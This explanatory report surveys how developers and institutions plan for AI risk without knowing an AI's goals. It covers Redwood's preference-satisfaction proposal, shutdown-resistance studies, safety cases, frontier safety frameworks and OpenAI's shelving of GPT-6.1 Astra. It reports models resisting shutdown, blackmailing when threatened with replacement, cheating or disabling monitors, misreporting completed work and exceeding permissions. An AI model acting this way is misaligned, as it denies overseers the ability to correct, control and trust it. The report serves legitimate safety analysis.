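Retraining is meant to remove an unwanted motive. In 2026, Redwood Research proposed satisfying some of these motives instead. If an AI wants a grader to give it a high score, developers can record that score with almost no effort. If they refuse, the AI has a reason to get the score by cheating or by disabling the system that monitors it. The proposal compares such a motive to hunger, which isn't noble but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

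Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed cheap reward and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI has no preference between the two. They would then give it this reward on every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

An AI whose wants are all easy to satisfy would then have little to gain from rebelling. In theory, it should rebel only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. An AI that is 90% confident would need about an 89% chance of success, while one that is 50% confident would need only about a 50% chance. The engineer's promise to keep the scheduler in use has the same weakness, because it works only if the scheduler believes her.

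This remedy depends heavily on the AI's motive. An AI that wants a high score on its current task is much easier to satisfy than one that wants influence over the model a company actually uses, even though both aim to do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns more generally that motives close to reward-seeking carry different risks.

The remedy could do harm if the AI has the wrong mixture of motives. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the easy part leaves power as its main unmet aim. The AI would still not want to lose its reward by getting caught, which reduces the danger somewhat. But developers would need fairly good evidence that it had no such ambition, and this is harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

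The AI might also deny having any such wants. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally said that it had no preferences of its own to satisfy. That may be true, or the model may have thought that the researcher would disapprove of them. Some readers of the proposal also expected a satisfied AI to work less hard, which developers can test before they use the method widely. Redwood Research doesn't claim that the method would work for AI systems far more powerful than humanity, which might be confident of winning. It hopes that satisfied AIs of roughly today's kind would do more honest work on safety research that people find hard to check.

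Anthropic has already done something similar on a small scale. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company has since committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and to interviewing the models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

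Keeping the weights may reassure a model that wants to go on existing, but it offers much less to one that wants to change the world. *On model weight preservation* objects that if a company had to shut down a very dangerous AI in a hurry, keeping its weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the AI might get them out itself. One reader suggested storing them offline in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox. That would reduce the risk, but the company would still have to decide whether preserving this particular model justified the remaining risk, and that depends partly on what the model wants.

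### The dispute over resistance to shutdown

In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some AI models interfered with an attempt to shut them down while they were working on a set of problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered unclear instructions as an explanation, in contrast to the worry that the models wanted to survive. The models had been told to finish their work and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which mattered more. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle.

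When the researchers told the model clearly that the shutdown took priority, its resistance disappeared in their tests, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. The resistance also disappeared when the shutdown came after the model had finished its work. Palisade, using different wording, found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive, although it did not rule out a mild one.

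The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the instructions were unclear, developers should write better ones and check how models interpret them. If the models have a drive to survive, better instructions may hide the drive in one situation, but it could still affect the models' behavior in another.

In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader argued that it hardly matters whether a model's goal came from a user or from training, because instrumental convergence gives the model a reason to avoid shutdown either way. Developers can forbid one bad behaviour at a time, but they can't list all of them in advance. Another commenter thought the source of the goal mattered a great deal. If a model gets its goals from its instructions, developers can add an overriding rule, such as never doing anything its creators would object to if they fully understood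 it. That rule wouldn't work on a model that brings its own goal to every conversation.

A third reader recalled that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the threat of replacement alone led most models to blackmail, even when the replacement shared their aims. Anthropic couldn't say how much a wish to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up each contributed.

Developers should write clearer instructions whatever caused the behaviour, because doing so takes almost no effort. Their next step depends on the motive. If the trouble was only a confusing instruction, they can reasonably move on. If the model has a lasting goal of its own, they need to retrain it or restrict what it can reach. The second commenter's proposal also suggests a useful test of whether one general rule prevents behaviour that nobody thought to mention. The first commenter predicted that it would not.

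### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

Safety researchers usually separate misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which the AI does harm of its own accord. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the distinction. As AI systems become more independent, a person who wants to misuse one will simply tell it to do something harmful. What follows may look much the same as if the AI had started it.

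Ngo argues that the technical work largely overlaps too. Monitoring users for misuse requires much the same tools as monitoring an AI for misalignment. A model that hides its real aims until the right moment resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change its behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Both make a model do something bad, and they differ only in whether an AI or a person wrote them.

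He would replace the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. The people might be in charge, or the AI systems might, or nobody might know which. He thinks who is in charge usually makes no difference to what others should do.

AI control depends even less on the details. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* traces AI control to people who took the possibility of a scheming AI seriously and asked what precautions it implied. Developers can therefore use control without first establishing that an AI is scheming.

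Ngo sets aside whether a person or a machine is in charge, but he thinks the size of the group involved and the place where the system runs still matter. He says that bioweapons are a very different problem depending on who makes them. Keeping powerful models off the internet may make sense if the worry is terrorists, but states will have the models anyway, and releasing them openly might help everyone else defend themselves. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas also calls for a different response from one that a million customers use or one that runs throughout a major army.

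*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, keeps the older categories and gives more attention to people's motives. Its threat models for misuse describe who might attack, what they want and what an AI would add to their abilities. These details help show which safeguards would work best and how strong they must be. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to foresee which safeguards will suit AI systems far beyond today's, as defenders of general measures would expect.

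Each approach seems right for different measures. Engineers can build a monitor that looks for stolen passwords without knowing who wants them. But in the version of the electricity case where a manager told the scheduler to tidy the log, the engineer needs to know that a person was responsible. Retraining the scheduler would waste money, because the manager could give the same order to its replacement.

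### Where the danger is stopped

Cappelen and colleagues ask how people might survive for thousands of years. They deliberately ignore how AI would destroy humanity, so they don't compare the chances that it would use weapons, release a virus or gradually take over people's economic power. They conclude that the right policy depends heavily on which kind of survival is most likely, even though their approach should favour the view that details don't matter.

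They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build an extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. In the alignment story, such AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some of these systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

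A technical plateau would leave researchers free to work on less dramatic risks. If a ban is the best hope, people should be ready to use AI accidents as arguments for one. Under the alignment story, it makes sense to research AI goals, but also to treat AI systems as partners, possibly with rights, so that they have less reason to fight people. Investing in space might also help by reducing competition over resources. Under the oversight story, people need better ways to detect and disable dangerous systems.

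The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the overall risk by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance of working, and about 66% if every layer has only a 10% chance.

One imagined forecaster gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The risk that all four layers fail is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of alignment would lower the risk to about 17.3%, compared with 18% for oversight and 18.9% for a ban. Another imagined forecaster gives the four layers chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for a risk of about 48%, and would gain most from adding ten points to the chance of a ban. If ten points are equally hard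 to gain everywhere, the first forecaster should therefore start with alignment and the second with a ban, even though neither has said how an AI would kill people.

The policies can also conflict, because preventing an accident may prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that someone counting on a ban may prefer to hold companies liable after an accident instead of requiring a licence beforehand. But they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban and would do harm of its own.

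On the first forecaster's figures, safety technology that raised the chance that oversight works from 40% to 50% would increase the overall risk only if it also reduced the chance of a ban from 20% to below 4%. Most safety work seems unlikely to cause such a large fall, though a system that prevented an accident that everyone would have remembered might.

It is hard to plan safety measures without considering how AI would cause destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if an AI clearly caused it and developers could not easily have fixed the fault. A failed attack might meet both conditions. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an identifiable accident, and oversight could not detect a plan because no system would have one.

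## How institutions plan for harms they cannot specify

Governments planned for unknown disasters long before AI became a concern, using an approach that emergency managers call all-hazards planning. A county emergency manager in the United States cannot know whether the next disaster will be a flood, a wildfire or a chemical leak, but any of them may force people out of their homes. *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the main planning guide of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), therefore advises communities to write one base plan, which sets out who is in charge and how agencies work together, with annexes for common tasks such as evacuation and shelter. Further annexes cover needs specific to one hazard, such as decontaminating people after a chemical leak.

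A town that follows the guide writes one evacuation plan instead of perhaps ten, and its staff can practise that plan more often. The plan may also help in a disaster nobody thought of, if evacuating is the right response. But planners still need details, so they begin by listing the hazards their community faces. They can't tell which tasks are common to those hazards until they have compared them.

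A poor list of scenarios produces a poor general plan. In the mid-2000s, the US government wrote 15 scenarios to guide national preparedness, and 12 of them were terrorist attacks. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, critics argued that a system meant to cover all hazards had neglected natural disasters. The right way to do a task that many hazards share, such as sheltering evacuees, can also change with the hazard. Officials usually open large shelters when a hurricane approaches, but in 2020 crowded shelters would have spread Covid-19, so Louisiana put many evacuees in hotels.

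The comparison with AI works best for harms whose effects are already familiar. A hospital that loses power needs generators whether a storm, a criminal or an AI cut the supply. The comparison is much weaker for an AI takeover. Emergency managers can plan for floods using records of thousands of them, but they have no records of a takeover. Unlike a flood, an AI could also study the emergency plan and act when the plan was least likely to work. Emergency managers also count on help from places the disaster has not reached, and a takeover might leave no such places.

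### Preparing for how an enemy fights

Armed forces face opponents who adapt. During the 1990s, US defence planners decided how large a force they needed mainly by imagining two regional wars at about the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. The *Quadrennial Defense Review*, which the Department of Defense published on 30 September 2001, replaced this "threat-based" planning with a "capabilities-based" model that focused more on how an adversary might fight than on who it was or where the war would be. The department had largely finished the review before the attacks of 11 September, which came from an enemy that neither imagined war included.

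In this kind of planning, planners consider how an enemy might attack and set aside who the enemy is and what it wants. An air force needs some protection against missiles aimed at its runways, whoever fires them. Similarly, a company guarding the weights of an AI model has to know how a thief could copy them, and much of its security would be the same whether the thief was a spy, a criminal or the model itself.

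Critics of capabilities-based planning asked how planners with no particular enemy could know when to stop buying weapons. An enemy with 20 missiles calls for different defences than one with 2,000, and anyone who wants a new weapon can imagine an opponent it would defeat. In 2002 Paul Davis of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, gave an influential definition of the method that partly answers this question. It requires planners to work within a budget that makes them choose, and to test a proposed force against many different scenarios. Davis held that the method needs more scenarios than threat-based planning did.

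Planning around how an enemy fights also leaves out deterrence. To work out what would persuade an enemy not to fight, a government has to know what the enemy wants. Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources depends on knowing what the AI wants.

### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision-making is a way for planners to choose when they can't agree on how likely different futures are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and water agencies have since used it to plan for climate change.

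The planners first list their possible policies, their uncertainties, and their criteria for success. They use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, then look for conditions shared by the futures where a policy fails. A water agency might find that its plan fails mainly when rainfall drops and a new reservoir opens late. The planners revise the policy to address that weakness and test it again. They consider probabilities only near the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

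The engineer with the deceptive repair scheduler can do a small version of this by hand. She was choosing among three measures without knowing which of two motives the scheduler had. For each motive, a measure's regret is the extra harm she would suffer by choosing it instead of the best measure for that motive.

| Measure | Regret if it wants a short list | Regret if it wants to avoid replacement | Largest regret |
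|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the system | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Promise to keep it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Use a paper log | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The paper log is not the best measure against any single goal the scheduler might have, but it is never far from the best. It has the lowest expected harm if the chance that the scheduler wants a short list is between about 29% and 62.5%. She therefore only has to judge whether the chance falls within that range, not defend her exact estimate of 60%, though that estimate is uncomfortably close to the upper limit.

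Next she looks for a future in which the paper log would fail, such as one where the scheduler persuades technicians not to report faults at all. She could add surprise inspections of a few substations and compare the measures again.

The method's weakness is that a computer varies only what people tell it to vary, so ten thousand simulated futures may all share one mistaken assumption. Water agencies have decades of measurements and fairly good models of rivers, whereas nobody has a tested model that connects decisions about AI training to catastrophes. AI planners can still ask where each policy would fail, but any figures they produced would mostly be based on their own guesses.

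### What AI rules and company policies require

AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, counts twelve companies that had done so. Most of these policies resemble the 2001 defence review. They name abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, but usually do not specify what goals it would have.

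Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company must write risk scenarios for each, but it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

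The Code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control. A company therefore has to consider tendencies that would be dangerous with many different goals, but it need not say which final goal a model might have. Thorstad's critics and defenders of instrumental convergence could share a position close to this, since it involves investigating power-seeking without assuming that every AI will seek power.

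OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models that the company uses only internally, if the risk is that they will get around oversight. Covering internal models matters because a company could lose control of a system before selling it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three areas that met these criteria in April 2025 were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself.

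Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because the thresholds describe what a model can do, a model could reach this level without any wish to attack anyone.

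Capability thresholds have an advantage because developers can test what a model does on a hacking task more easily than they can establish its motives. But the criteria exclude dangers that are hard to measure. In 2025, OpenAI used a separate group of "research categories" for several abilities closely related to loss of control, including undermining safeguards and replicating without help. It was still developing threat models for them. Gradual disempowerment might count as impossible to remedy, but the contribution of any one model would be difficult to measure.

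The events of 2026 showed that this arrangement was too narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as the two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training. The AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI calling for an approach that extends beyond its existing framework, and chief executive Sam Altman saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company began to rewrite the framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

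Anthropic has asked about motives more directly. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, quotes Anthropic's requirement to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how the company has reduced them. In a pilot report on sabotage that year, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals. It then examined specific ways a model with such goals could do harm, such as deliberately doing poor safety research. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, makes regular risk reports a central part of the policy. These bring together a model's capabilities, the threat models the company has considered and the safeguards it uses.

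The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse and for automated AI research. In a more exploratory part on misalignment, the company considers whether a model could reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control. The company can assess this ability before it has any evidence that a model would try to deceive anyone.

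| Document | Motive | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Tendencies such as power-seeking, but no particular final goal | Scenarios, in as much detail as the company judges appropriate | Four named kinds of risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Largely open | Three tracked areas of capability | A minimum number of casualties or amount of damage |
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Evidence about whether a model has dangerous goals | Threat models chosen by the company | An overall judgement of catastrophic risk |
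| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Ability to deceive more than any wish to | Capability levels in named areas | Severe harm, with the exact events mostly open |

All of these documents call for some detail about how a misaligned AI could cause harm, even if only the kind of ability it would need, but none calls for a company to predict exactly what the AI would want.

### Safety cases

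Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to take precautions, but not to judge whether those precautions are good enough. Companies have begun to address this problem with safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

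A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If the electricity company wanted to keep its scheduler, it might claim that the scheduler would not cause a serious power cut. It could support this by arguing that the scheduler cannot delete a fault without leaving a trace, that technicians report faults even when the scheduler discourages them, and that someone checks these traces and reports every week. Each smaller claim addresses one way the scheduler could cause a power cut. The company has to list these ways because "nothing will go seriously wrong" is a claim about every possible failure, and no single test can establish it.

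How much a developer needs to know about an AI system's motives depends on how it argues that the system is safe. In a 2024 report, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that controls would stop it from causing one even if it tried. Neither argument requires knowing the system's goals. A developer can also argue that the system is capable of doing great harm but can be trusted not to, which requires evidence about its motives. As AI systems become more capable, it will be harder to argue that they are unable to do harm, so evidence about motives may become more important.

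On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in AI training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training and not the use of finished models.

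According to 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk separately in a "dissent report". OpenAI's chief scientist and its senior leaders for research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The monitoring system must reliably catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

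The main objection to a list of known failures is that it omits any failure nobody has thought of, so nobody looks for that failure or builds a safeguard against it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

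The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose 90% of the danger comes from failures on a developer's list and 10% from failures nobody has thought of. If safeguards remove 99% of the listed danger and none of the rest, 10.9% of the original danger remains. Removing 99.9% of the listed danger would lower this only to about 10.1%, because almost all of the remaining danger comes from failures that aren't on the list.

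A safety document can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Three years later, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. AI companies have much less experience with their systems, but they have commercial reasons to conclude that training can continue.

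Defenders of safety cases can reply that a failure nobody has thought of goes unexamined whether or not anyone writes a list. A written list at least lets outsiders point out what is missing. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October. This supports both sides, since outsiders added to a list that insiders had left incomplete.

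A better reply is that a developer can organise the list around steps that many stories share, instead of including every story from beginning to end. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI brought in that November, is taking this approach. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such subversion, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A model whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is a high score would both count as failures if they secretly worked against their developers. The claims therefore apply whatever a model's final goal is, but they would not cover a disaster in which every system did what its developers asked.

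General safeguards also help with failures that nobody has listed. In the earlier calculation, another layer that halved every danger would reduce the remaining 10.9% to about 5.5%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such layers. The company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment, so that people can find the gaps. But no layer is likely to work equally well against every danger, and a model that finds a gap in the isolation may also be able to avoid the monitors.

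### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model without needing a complete account of the catastrophe it might cause. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but internal tests found that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

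Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

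The company could act on this without knowing whether the model wanted approval, wanted to finish its tasks or had no stable goal. It also didn't have to explain how misleading a user about a spreadsheet might lead to human extinction. This is good evidence that observed behavior can justify a safety decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards, even though it had reached the highest capability level in cybersecurity, while the decision about its successor depended on how the model behaved.

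Still, OpenAI needed some details. Someone had settled the method in advance by choosing to test for honesty about completed work and respect for permission, and by setting how much failure was too much. The company also planned to investigate what had caused the decline, because it hoped to train the same underlying model further, and repairing a model requires knowing much more about causes than withholding it does.

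The decision was also fairly easy to make. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month, and an agent that misreports its work is a poor product even if it threatens nobody. According to thezvi, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision was separate from the pause in training that followed another incident that month. A company might find it much harder to withhold a model that users loved and that gave it a large lead over its rivals.

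Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, having resumed training without internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article in Russian, reports that Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Scrapping the earlier version therefore only briefly delayed OpenAI's release of increasingly capable models.

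Waiting for AI to misbehave before adding safeguards works only if the first serious incident is survivable. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, criticised the industry's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Testing may also miss misconduct, because a model that hid it successfully would have passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

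### Limits on capability

In December 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that requires even less knowledge of an AI's goals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) describes a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its capabilities grew far beyond their understanding.

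OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A regulator could in principle apply such a limit without considering motives or methods.

The figure is a crude guide. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' results are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

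OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Even this very general measure is therefore aimed at one specific risk, that a model will do harm without its monitors noticing. Anyone setting the limit would have to decide which kinds of behaviour the monitors must be able to catch.
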